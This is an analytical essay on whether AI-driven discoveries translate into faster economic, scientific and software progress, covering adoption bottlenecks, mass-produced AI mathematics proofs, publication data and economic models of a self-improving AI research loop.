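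Firms have moved more slowly. In a regular US Census Bureau survey, the share of firms that said they use AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026) and *AI and Employment* (by the economist Alex Tabarrok, August 2026). At that pace, about half of American firms would use AI by the early 2030s. These figures count every firm equally, whatever its size, so the share of people who work for a firm that uses AI is probably higher.

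Large companies are further ahead, but many have seen little effect on their profits. In *The state of AI in 2026*, the consultancy McKinsey (August 2026) reports that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion are expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. The share of companies that reported any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent. This fits the J-curve, since companies may be paying for changes that have yet to bring in money, but it would also fit if the tools do not help much. Profits are also an imperfect test, because if every firm in an industry cuts its costs, competition may force them to pass the whole gain on to customers.

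### Institutions can change

AI could make discoveries cheaper to adopt. That would weaken the claim that faster theory would change little, which depends on adoption staying slow even when discoveries become plentiful. Workers can ask a chatbot how to use an unfamiliar machine, and programmers can use AI to connect new software to a company's old databases, which used to be a long and expensive job. Small firms that cannot afford a consultant may benefit most.

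When AI speeds up one part of an institution, work may pile up at another. The neuroscientist Tim Requarth gives science as an example in *AI won't fix a broken system* (2026). In the United States, grant applications have grown from four pages in the 1950s to more than 100, and a former official of the National Institutes of Health says that scientists spend about 45 per cent of their time on administration. AI could help scientists write applications, but it could also help them submit more. Requarth cites a study in which scientists who used language models posted up to 60 per cent more manuscripts. People still have to read the extra applications and manuscripts, or decide to trust a machine to do it. Requarth concludes that faster tools will not solve the problem. That seems too pessimistic if AI also becomes good at reviewing, though funding bodies would have to agree to use it.

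Competition puts pressure on organisations to adopt new technology quickly. When dockers at Tilbury, near London, refused to handle containers in the late 1960s, much of the trade went to Felixstowe and to ports on the continent, and the refusal ended in 1970. States also react to rivals. The United States set up NASA within a year of the Soviet Union's launch of the first satellite in October 1957. Planning authorities, courts and public hospitals face much less of this pressure because their users cannot easily go elsewhere. Competition may therefore speed up the use of AI in trade and defence but have almost no effect on housing.

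Governments can loosen rules quickly in an emergency. Before 2020, Medicare, the US public health insurance for older people, paid for video appointments mainly when a rural patient travelled to a clinic to take the call. The government waived most of these limits in March 2020. According to the US Department of Health and Human Services, Medicare patients had about 840,000 remote appointments in 2019 and 52.7 million in 2020. Video calls had already worked for years, so a change in payment rules and a strong reason to stay at home were enough to raise the number of remote appointments 63-fold.

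However, an emergency that people blame on a technology slows its adoption. In the "flash crash" of 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. Automated trading probably played a part, and regulators then introduced new curbs on trading. A serious accident with AI could delay its adoption for years.

The assumption that the later steps would not go much faster is too strong for many commercial uses. It is more plausible where a few people can block a change, benefit from blocking it and face no competitor.

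### Discoveries that need no one's consent

Some discoveries hardly have to spread. Google said in 2025 that its AlphaEvolve system had found a better rule for assigning jobs to computers, and that the rule was freeing an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's computing capacity worldwide. Google owned the computers, so it did not need to persuade anyone else to adopt the rule.

The same is true of many harmful uses, as Kapoor and Narayanan accept in a 2026 post on their newsletter, also called *AI as Normal Technology*. An attacker does not have to go through slow organisational adoption, so their case for slow economic effects gives no reason to expect slow harm. They say harm depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability.

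The Stanford economist Charles Jones argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that bottlenecks may slow the benefits of AI but speed up its risks, because people have to improve nearly every link in a chain to gain a lot but can do a lot of damage by breaking only one. He is not the Benjamin Jones whose model of research uses the same idea of weak links.

Under the harmonic average in Benjamin Jones's model, strong bottlenecks mean that a large improvement in one task raises total output much less than an equally large decline lowers it. Suppose a process has ten equally important tasks, each with an output of 1. If one task becomes ten times as productive, the output of the whole process rises from 1 to 10/(9 + 0.1), or about 1.10, a gain of 10 per cent. If one task instead becomes a tenth as productive, the output falls to 10/(9 + 10), or about 0.53, a loss of 47 per cent.

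This describes the immediate damage, which people usually repair. In 2017 the NotPetya computer virus stopped work at ports, factories and a large drug company. The White House put the cost at about $10 billion, or only around 0.01 per cent of world output that year. An attack that spread faster than people could repair the damage, or that struck several links at once, could be far worse.

In computer security, the time taken to install repairs may delay defence even if AI speeds up finding and repairing flaws. Chan and colleagues think that attack and defence might keep pace, because both could move at the speed of AI, but the WannaCry attack showed how slow installation can be. Microsoft issued a repair for the flaw in March 2017. In May, the attack disrupted at least a third of hospital trusts in England, where many computers still lacked the update. The National Audit Office (2017), in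 *Investigation: WannaCry cyber attack and the NHS*, reported an estimate of more than 19,000 cancelled appointments. The defence depended on thousands of separate decisions, while the attackers did not need anyone's cooperation. Automatic updates would reduce the delay, but hospitals cannot always use them, since a scanner may need new safety checks after each change.

The gap is wider in biology because vaccines, unlike viruses, need factories and clinics. Chan and colleagues add that the order in which capabilities arrive matters. If AI systems become skilled in biology before their developers have good safeguards against misuse, society will face the danger before it has protection.

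Military discoveries fall somewhere in between. A government can use one in secret, without asking the public or waiting for a market. In 1932 the Polish mathematician Marian Rejewski worked out the wiring of the German army's Enigma cipher machine, using algebra and some documents that French intelligence had bought from a German official. The discovery was largely theoretical, and its value depended on the Germans not learning of it. But Britain needed specially built machines and thousands of staff at Bletchley Park to read Enigma messages on a large scale during the Second World War. Even a shortcut in code-breaking may need an organisation to apply it, though far fewer people have to agree to its use than for a new medicine.

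Rivals might also catch up. Chan and colleagues note that the spread of capabilities could help preserve checks on power, and that advances that favour defence could make relations between states more stable. Neither would help much if one side could act on its lead within weeks.

Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to prepare for misuse by strengthening defences throughout society. They expect attempts to keep powerful AI out of the wrong hands to fail, because rivals can match leading systems within months. These defences do not depend on a single barrier, but public bodies have to pay for them, staff have to learn to use them and thousands of organisations have to put them in place. They therefore face the same delays that Kapoor and Narayanan expect to hold back the benefits of AI.

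## Where AI has sped up one step, has the whole gone faster?

AI has already made one step much faster in mathematics, software and some laboratories, so researchers can check how much of the extra output gets through the later steps. This evidence about AI is more direct than the evidence from electric motors and shipping containers.

### The mathematics of October 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open mathematical problems. An unreleased model did most of the work. OpenAI had given it about 4,000 problems, and most results followed one fixed procedure that used about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing on average, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. A mathematician might spend years on one of these problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, estimate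 very roughly that the computing costs $100 to $1,000 per result. If the failed attempts cost as much as the successful ones, OpenAI spent about $1,100 to $11,000 per problem in the collection.

OpenAI claims full solutions to 63 per cent of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27 per cent. Somebody has to check the proofs, and many come with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step. The share of main results with a Lean version is about 42 per cent according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), and about a third according to *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on AI and mathematics, perhaps because the two count the results differently. When OpenAI announced a much smaller batch in August, in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*,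 every result had a Lean version, so the number of proofs has grown faster than the number checked this way.

The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because one contained a sign error and the other two depended on it. It also revised 14 others, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), expects most of the results to be correct or repairable but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory. He thought seven were noteworthy, and only one had a Lean check, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

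Even a successful Lean check can mislead, because the computer verifies the statement in the code, which may differ from the one in the paper. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found such a mismatch in an earlier OpenAI proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, but a different one from the paper's.

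Checking may not hold mathematics back for long. In September, Anthropic's AI agents took 11 days to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, a language that lets computers check proofs. By November, Anthropic's researchers said they could do it in 30 hours, almost nine times as fast. A startup called Axiom Math has since translated a proof tens of thousands of pages long, and says it found 96 minor errors in the published papers.

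Understanding a proof is still slow. Bañuelos (2026), in *Setecientos problemas y una pregunta (II)*, reports that Constantin Kogler, a researcher in Princeton, and a colleague spent ten days understanding and rewriting a proof that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had found. OpenAI published its own version four hours before they published theirs. Bañuelos also reports that mathematicians have become more reluctant to share unfinished work. Some of the new papers are very badly written. In ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have rejected it.

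This matters because mathematicians read proofs partly to learn methods they can use elsewhere. If they can't follow a proof, they learn that the statement is true but little else. AI systems might use the methods without any human understanding them, and four other papers in OpenAI's collection already cite its best-known result, on the Riemann zeta function.

Nobody appears to have found a practical use for any of the 722 manuscripts yet. The zeta function governs how the prime numbers are spaced, and the new proof rules out zeros of the function in a region where mathematicians had never managed to do so. The proof has passed a Lean check and, if it holds up, is an extraordinary achievement, but Leech and colleagues rate its practical value as "none". It removes chance from some algorithms, such as tests of whether a number is prime, but the versions that rely on chance are already fast.

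On 26 October, OpenAI announced a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a common assumption about how quickly computers can solve certain problems. This result might matter sooner, because a faster algorithm needs no factory or clinical trial. But an algorithm that is faster in theory may beat existing ones only on problems far larger than anyone needs to solve.

### From Euler's theorem to encryption

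Two months is too short to judge pure mathematics. In 1763, Leonhard Euler published a theorem about the remainders left when powers of one whole number are divided by another. Hardly anyone outside mathematics had a use for it until 1977, when Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman built the encryption method RSA on it.

In a small example, a receiver chooses two primes, 3 and 11, and publishes their product, 33, together with the power 3. To send the number 4, you calculate 4³ = 64, divide by 33 and send the remainder, 31. The receiver raises 31 to a secret power, 7, divides by 33 and gets the remainder 4. This works because φ(33) is 20, and 3 × 7 is one more than 20, so by Euler's theorem applying both powers returns the original message. Anyone who can split 33 into its primes can work out the secret power. Real keys are hundreds of digits long, and nobody knows how to factor them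 in a reasonable time with an ordinary computer.

This application came 214 years after the theorem, but faster thinking would have saved little of that time, because few people needed a way to send secret messages to strangers before there were computer networks. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea of public-key encryption in 1976, and Rivest, Shamir and Adleman had a working method within about a year. Clifford Cocks, at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, had found essentially the same method in one evening in 1973, but the agency kept it secret until 1997.

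We can't infer the usual interval from one famous case, especially one that people remember partly because the interval was so long. But the case does suggest that unused theorems can be valuable later. If AI proves more of them now, engineers may find the mathematics ready when they need it, although they will still have to know it exists.

### More code, but few more downloads

Software reaches its users much faster than mathematics does. At one firm with 802 developers, He and colleagues (July 2026) found that code submissions rose to 2.09 times the baseline. That is a large gain in an early step, but it comes from a single firm, and we can't tell from the number of submissions whether customers got more or better software.

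Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and that downloads did not rise to match. MIT Sloan published these findings in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). The contrast is even greater if we count lines of code, which rose more than tenfold according to Brand's *Where is the acceleration of science?* (2026).

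By Amdahl's law, if coding became 2.8 times as fast and releases 1.3 times as frequent, coding must have taken about 36 per cent of the time between releases. Even instant coding would then make releases only about 1.6 times as frequent. The calculation is crude because it treats more coding activity as faster coding, and it uses the largest effect the economists found, an increase of 180 per cent.

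The other 64 per cent would include deciding what to build, testing it and agreeing that it is ready. AI can probably speed up some of this too. Demand is another limit, because someone who already has a good calendar app has little reason to download another, however easily programmers can now write one. Download counts also don't show whether a program became more reliable, and they leave out the large amount of software that companies write for their own use.

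### More papers

Papers are the easiest thing to count in science as a whole. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Nature, 2026), Qianyue Hao and colleagues analysed 41 million papers in the natural sciences, using a language model to identify those whose research relied on AI. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, and were cited almost five times as often. But the AI papers covered a range of topics about 5 per cent narrower, possibly because AI works best where data is already plentiful.

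The study cannot show that AI caused the threefold difference. Productive scientists with large teams and good computers may be more likely to use AI. The data also go back to 1980, so much of the research used older machine-learning tools instead of chatbots or agents.

*Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Kusumegi and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, covers newer tools, using data on about two million preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. The researchers estimated from the wording of abstracts when each scientist began to write with a language model, and compared output before and after. After adopting one, scientists posted about a third more papers on arXiv, a site used mainly in physics, mathematics and computer science, and over 50 per cent more on sites for biology and the social sciences. Many of them probably saved time on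 writing English, since the gains were largest among researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions.

This comparison is better because it follows the same people over time, but they may have started using AI just when they had more results to write up. The study also found that polished writing had become a worse guide to quality. More complex language went with a better chance of publication in papers written without AI, but a worse chance in papers written with it.

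Brand searched twenty years of arXiv records and the full text of about 70,000 papers for the jump in total output we might expect if many scientists write a third more papers. The number of papers in the main AI category had more than quadrupled in recent years, but in most other fields he found at most a slight and recent acceleration. The number of theorems per paper had not changed.

Established authors, whom he defined as those with a paper on arXiv before 2020, did put their names on more papers each year. But when he divided the credit for each paper among its co-authors, their output was flat. Suppose three people who used to write one paper each now put all three names on all three papers. Each has three times as many publications, but the group still produces three papers.

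Brand also had AI agents review 4,800 proofs. Errors that an AI can catch were, if anything, more common in 2025 than before. They should have become rarer if mathematicians were using AI to check their work, so he suggests that most were still not doing so.

These findings may be more consistent than they seem. If a fifth of scientists use AI and write a third more papers, the total rises by only about 7 per cent, which is easy to miss in a field that grows every year. Brand's sample also largely predates the models of mid-2026. He examined one site, without a comparison group, and had an AI judge the proofs, so his analysis is useful for checking claims that a boom has already happened, but not for checking forecasts of a later one.

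None of this research follows new ideas all the way to products. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024) appeared to, but it can't be relied on as evidence that the whole process went faster. MIT, where its author had been a doctoral student, said in *Assuring an accurate research record* that it had "no confidence" in the paper's data. The paper, which attracted a lot of attention, had reported that materials scientists at a large company discovered 44 per cent more materials with AI, which led to more patents and more new products.

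### Could AI slow science?

In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argued in their newsletter that AI could make science slower. Scientists publish far more papers than they did a century ago, but by several measures progress has not kept up. If producing papers is not what limits progress, they write, using AI may be like adding lanes to a motorway when the traffic is held up at a toll booth.

One reason is that attention is limited. Johan Chu and James Evans studied 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers for *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021). In fields with more new papers each year, a larger share of citations went to already famous papers, and new papers were less likely to become widely known. Researchers who cannot read everything tend to rely on work that everyone knows. Many more AI-written papers could therefore make it harder for a good new idea to be noticed.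 Chu and Evans showed a correlation, though, and large fields may have other reasons to cite the same classic papers.

Errors could spread too. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) collected reviews that had found the same kind of mistake in 294 papers across 17 fields. Researchers had let information about the answers leak into the data they used to train their models, so the models looked more accurate than they were. When Kapoor and Narayanan corrected several papers that claimed to predict civil wars with complex models, the models no longer outperformed decades-old statistical methods.

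Careless use of chatbots adds another kind of error, references to works that do not exist. Maxim Topaz and colleagues checked nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers and found such references in one paper in 2,828 in 2023 and one in 277 in early 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*. The rate rose tenfold, but still only about 0.4 per cent of papers were affected.

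Narayanan and Kapoor worry most that accurate predictions could replace understanding. Ancient astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe kept improving their predictions by adding circles to the planets' paths. With a modern AI, they could have improved them further, and might have had even less reason to question the theory.

Some of their evidence is disputed. A 2023 study found that papers and patents had become much less disruptive since the middle of the twentieth century, but critics attribute much of the decline to papers whose references were missing from the database. The argument about attention also depends on people continuing to do the reading. If AI becomes good at finding the few important papers among thousands of poor ones, it could ease the limit on attention as well as increase the number of papers. At present it is much easier to use AI to write a paper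 than to trust it to judge one, so a slowdown is possible for some years even if later systems reverse it.

### A laboratory that works in a day

The geneticist Ran Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, thinks that AI has been speeding up the wrong steps of research. If reading the literature and thinking of hypotheses take only 5 per cent of a project, speeding them up saves very little time. American biologists wait 12 to 18 months for the money from a successful grant application, and then wait for ethics committees, animals and reviewers.

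His figure of 5 per cent is an illustration and leaves out data analysis and writing. Hebenstreit and colleagues consulted eight researchers, who put cognitive work at 73 per cent of their projects, although that figure included a lot of waiting.

Blekhman's best example is Capable, a startup in San Francisco. The company says it can go from an AI's drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the six parts of its system designs drugs. To make the rest fast enough, Capable built its own animal facility, got its experimental protocols approved in advance and kept vets on standby. Blekhman concludes that the speed came from reorganising the laboratory, not from the AI.

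This supports his claim that the physical steps mattered most, but it also weakens the argument that later steps will stay slow. Much of the delay in testing was waiting for approvals, staff and equipment, and a company with enough money could remove it. AI may also have given Capable a reason to remove it, since a laboratory that needs three months to design each molecule gains little from testing it overnight. Universities could copy some of this, and funding bodies could decide on grants sooner. But a 24-hour test can only show effects that appear within that time. The figure also comes from Capable itself, and a fast first test in mice does not shorten a trial in people.

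### Smith's golden age

The economics writer Noah Smith is much more optimistic. In an October 2026 essay on his newsletter Noahpinion, he predicts that the next few decades will be a golden age of science if civilisation survives. He argues that the number of good researchers has limited progress until now. Universities can train more scientists, but the most talented people tend to go into research first, so each expansion brings in less able ones. He cites Ekerdt and Wu (2024), who estimated that this effect had lowered the average ability of American researchers by 37 to 53 per cent.

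Smith says AI removes this limit because companies can run as many AI researchers as they have chips for. The machines do not need decades of training, and they can read the literature of every field. He gives the example of an OpenAI project on brain disease, in which thousands of agents each examined what happened in a mouse's brain when one gene stopped working, searched the literature and suggested explanations. OpenAI's team estimated that people would have needed months or a year for the same analysis.

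The agents' explanations still need to be tested by experiment, as OpenAI itself says. This is the main problem with Smith's case, because more researchers help only to the extent that laboratories can test their ideas. Smith also expects AI to eliminate the delay between an experiment and a theory that explains it, but he accepts that this delay is usually short. Watson and Crick needed about a year to work out the structure of DNA once they had the data, so faster theory would have brought the discovery forward by a year at most. The experiments that produced the data took much longer.

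Another of Smith's examples has not held up well. He writes that an OpenAI model proved that the Standard Model, physicists' theory of the known particles and forces, can be mathematically well-defined. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, says the proof released so far covers only part of the Standard Model, and only in a weak sense that the rules of the Millennium Prize for this problem exclude. Even a complete proof would make little practical difference, because physicists have long used the theory to make accurate predictions.

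Smith's argument about numbers is stronger than his examples. If every disease had a thousand times as many competent researchers, they would probably find many cheap experiments that nobody has had time to think of. Amodei's example of CRISPR suggests that such opportunities exist. Smith accepts that people may still have to do some of the long-term conceptual thinking, but doubts this will last.

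He also says it is far too early to know how much AI will raise productivity, and the evidence supports him on this point. The projects in Hebenstreit and colleagues' survey lasted six years on average. A similar project that began with the AI models of mid-2026 would end in about 2032, so we can learn almost nothing about it from 2025 papers.

### How to tell a delay from a ceiling

Someone who expects a boom can always say it has not arrived yet. To test this, we need to know how the data would differ depending on whether the later steps were only slow or could not handle more work.

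Suppose a field produces 100 ideas a year, tests all of them, and gets a useful result from one in ten. Each test takes four years. AI then triples the number of ideas to 300 a year. The table gives three possible outcomes.

| What happens | Tests begun each year | Ideas waiting after four years | Useful results a year, years 1 to 4 | Useful results a year from year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratories expand and the new ideas are as good as the old | 300 | 0 | 10 | 30 |
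| Laboratories cannot expand | 100 | 800 | 10 | 10 |
| Laboratories expand but the extra ideas are useless | 300 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

For four years, the number of useful results is the same in every row, so counting only results would reveal no difference between them. The number of tests begun is more informative. If laboratories cannot expand, it stays at 100 from the first year, while the queue grows by 200 a year and the price of laboratory time probably rises. If laboratories expand, only the success rate can show whether the extra ideas were any good, and it cannot do so until the fifth year.

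In mathematics, proofs piled up in October because people could not check them fast enough. Faster translation into Lean may clear that backlog within a year or two, which would make the slow checking a temporary delay. The backlog of proofs that nobody understands could last much longer. One way to measure it would be to count how many of the new results mathematicians use in their own work.

The earliest answer should come from software, because people can download a program as soon as it is released. If the extra releases are useful, downloads should catch up within a year or two, and firms that adopted AI first should see the rise first. If downloads still lag in 2028, delay is unlikely to be the reason. In medicine, the number of drugs entering phase 1 and how long they wait for a trial site would show within a few years whether trials can expand. But at today's speeds, a drug that entered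 phase 1 in late 2026 would not reach patients until 2037.

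## Could a self-improving AI remove the bottlenecks itself?

A drug that enters trials in late 2026 will take until 2037 only if clinics, companies and regulators keep working at today's speed. Many people who expect an intelligence explosion think a self-improving AI would raise that speed. It would first have to overcome the bottlenecks in its own improvement, because AI research also needs experiments, chips and data. It would then have to speed up work in the physical world, perhaps by directing people, designing robots, and building laboratories and factories that in turn build more of them.

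### How AI could speed up AI research

A company can improve its AI systems with better chips or with better software, which includes algorithms, code and training methods. New chips take years to develop and manufacture, but researchers can use better software almost at once. Chan and colleagues therefore focus on a loop that needs no new chips. Once AI can do all the research, better software gives the company more or better AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers then improve the software again.

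The AI workforce would be huge from the start. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers, if expert-level systems cost about as much to run as today's. They get this range by dividing the amount of text OpenAI's computers can generate in a day by the amount a model generates to do one day of a researcher's work.

Two effects slow the loop down. Researchers who work at the same time often duplicate one another's efforts, and good ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. To see whether the loop can overcome this, let A stand for the quality of the software and E for research effort. Economists often assume that A improves at a rate proportional to

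E^λ × A^(1 − β)

where λ now measures how much extra effort speeds up progress, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research, E grows in proportion to A. The percentage growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ − β), so it rises as the software improves if λ is greater than β, and falls if λ is smaller.

The ratio λ/β is called the returns to research effort, or r. It is roughly the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is below 1, progress slows. If r is 1, progress continues at a steady percentage rate. If r is above 1, each doubling in quality takes less time than the last.

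Thorstad doubts that AI research can escape diminishing returns. For example, the capacity of computer chips kept doubling about every two years from 1971 to 2014 only because companies put in ever more people and money. By 2014, a unit of research effort achieved about one-eighteenth as much as in 1971. This shows that ideas got much harder to find, but r can still exceed 1 if the number of researchers grows fast enough. Chip companies had to find and train people, whereas better software would directly increase the supply of AI researchers.

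In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r from past progress in three areas of AI research, with central estimates from 1.2 to 1.9. Chan and colleagues average the underlying figures to get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. They assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace. The last row of this table follows from their figures. The other rows repeat the calculation for lower values of r, with β at 1.

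| r | Second doubling | Ninth doubling | All nine doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5.2 months | 13.6 months | 6.3 years |
| 1 | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 3.4 years |
| 1.4 | 3.4 months | 2 weeks | 1.4 years |

If r is 1.4 and no other bottleneck appears, progress is more than ten times as fast after nine doublings, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks. That pace could not last long, because the same formula gives infinitely good software less than two months later. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches physical limits.

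The estimates of r are also very uncertain. In two of the three areas, the 90 per cent range includes values below 1, and Ege Erdil and colleagues (2024) put r at 0.83 for computer chess. The data mostly come from years when companies were increasing their computing power, so some of the progress that researchers credit to better software may have depended on bigger computers. If so, r would be lower with a fixed number of chips. But most estimates leave out improvements that companies make after a model's main training run, and including these would raise r.

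The ninth doubling in the last row takes two weeks, but training a leading model can take three months or more. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) calls the time for one round of self-improvement the generation time. He proves that progress cannot grow towards infinity by a fixed date unless the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. If each round takes three months, a company gets four rounds a year, however large the improvement in each. Progress could still speed up a great deal if every round brought a larger gain than the last. Companies could also shorten the rounds by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, but nobody knows how much shorter the rounds could get.

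### Would computing power run out?

AI researchers usually test an idea by training a model with it, which takes computing power. If the number of chips stays the same, millions of AI researchers might have to queue for them, like Yudkowsky's astronomers waiting for telescope time. Careful thought could reduce the number of experiments they need, as in other sciences, but it is hard to say by how much.

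Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied whether people and computing power can substitute for each other, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Over these years, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If companies responded by buying much more computing power per employee, that would suggest that such substitution is possible.

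The simpler calculation treats research as a mixture of people and raw computing power. When pay rose by 1 per cent relative to the price of computing, companies used about 2.6 per cent more computing power per employee. The elasticity of substitution is therefore about 2.6, so a lot of extra thinking could make up for a shortage of chips.

Whitfill and Wu then replaced raw computing power with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the scale of its largest models. If the largest models need ten times as much computing power, each experiment does too, so a company with ten times as much computing power can run no more experiments than before. On this measure, experiments became more expensive relative to pay. The elasticity is about zero, which means extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments. Better software alone could then hardly cause an intelligence explosion.

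Which of these calculations to use depends on how well small experiments predict results in large models. AI researchers already use small models to forecast how larger ones will perform, but some methods work only at a large scale. In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), one researcher gives the example of training a model on people's ratings of its answers, which works with GPT-3 but may not improve the much smaller GPT-2.

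The data are too poor to settle the question. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 yearly observations and did not know how much computing power most of the companies used for research. They assumed that it was always a third of the amount used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. In effect, they assumed that the number of large experiments never changed, which they admit could make the second result badly wrong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a very different estimate, that OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research and development computing in 2024 for experiments and 10 per cent for final training runs. A company could get better evidence by giving its teams randomly chosen amounts of computing power and AI labour and comparing their progress.

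Many AI researchers also see computing power as a limit. In March 2024, Forethought asked five people who had worked at leading AI companies to imagine that every employee had 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. They guessed that this 900-fold increase in thinking would make AI progress 2 to 20 times as fast if computing power kept growing at its usual rate. By Amdahl's law, this implies that the work that would not speed up takes about 5 to 50 per cent of the time now.

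Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Computing power came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews, and data in five. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. People inside the companies know more about the newest systems, but their employers have a financial interest in optimism, and sceptics may be less likely to take such jobs. Both optimists and sceptics often expected AI to find coming up with good ideas harder than carrying them out.

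### How far the loop has got

Since those interviews, AI has taken over much more of the work. According to Anthropic figures reported by Chan and colleagues, AI wrote more than 80 per cent of the company's approved code in May 2026, up from a few per cent at the start of 2025. Anthropic has also divided its research into 378 kinds of task and weighted each by the staff time it takes. In August, AI did 26 per cent of this work with only high-level supervision, up from about 1 per cent early in the year. Anthropic used its own models to rate the tasks, so the figure is not an independent measurement.

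Despite this automation, Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of its overall pace of progress. Amdahl's law helps to explain why. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. AI would have to do half of the work instantly to double the pace. AI also speeds up research by helping people with the tasks it does not lead, but waiting for experiments slows research down. The share of code written by AI is an even poorer guide to the speed-up, since writing code is only one part of research.

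Cunningham and colleagues calculate how strong the loop would have to be to keep accelerating progress without more people or chips. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into a single score. On their figures, the loop sustains itself if a model that scores one point higher makes research at least 15 per cent more productive. The extra research would make software about 15 per cent more efficient, which would add roughly another point to the next model's score.

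So far, the gain seems to be below the threshold. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In spring 2026, Anthropic's engineers estimated that AI made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the estimated gain is about 9 per cent a point if spread evenly (1.09^16 ≈ 4). To reach the threshold, the engineers would have had to become about nine times as productive.

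Even the fourfold figure is probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, because people were judging their own work. But the average over 16 points may hide a recent acceleration, because the latest models may have helped much more per point than the earlier ones. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The loop probably does not sustain itself yet, but a calculation based on 2025 and early 2026 could soon be out of date.

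Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that most of these models treat enough weak researchers as equal to a brilliant one, when no number of first-year students could replace the best AI researchers. Tadepalli separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work that each chip produces on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, research has to wait for people to do the remaining tasks. If only capability improves, an AI company has to spread the same chips over more tasks. An intelligence explosion requires both to improve fast enough.

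Tadepalli calculates a value like r for each, and both have to exceed 1. Capability does so easily, with a central estimate of 3.45, but efficiency only just does, at 1.07. Both uncertainty ranges include values below 1. When Tadepalli ran the model 200,000 times with randomly varied inputs, 49 per cent of the runs ended in an intelligence explosion, a figure Tadepalli warns against reading as a probability. The result depends mostly on how fast efficiency improves, which nobody has measured well. None of the runs in the slowest fifth for efficiency ended in an explosion, compared with 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth.

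The capability estimate depends on a bold assumption about task length. AI can complete increasingly long tasks, and Tadepalli infers from 96 test tasks that each doubling of this length lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the work that only people could do before. Some research work, such as choosing what to study, is probably hard for reasons other than length. The model also leaves out the computing power that experiments need, so it may be too optimistic if experiments are the bottleneck.

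These studies are less independent than they look. Whitfill co-authored the estimates of r, the study of computing power and the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, and much of the data comes from one research group, Epoch AI.

### From better software to better chips

The loop could also grow beyond software. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill of Forethought, a research group in Oxford, distinguishes three versions. In a software explosion, AI improves only algorithms, data and code. In an AI-technology explosion, it also develops better chips. In a full-stack explosion, it also increases the number of chips by speeding up the factories and suppliers that make them. Each addition slows the loop, because a new chip takes longer to develop than a new algorithm, and a new factory takes longer still. But each also lets progress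 go further, since researchers are no longer limited to the chips they have.

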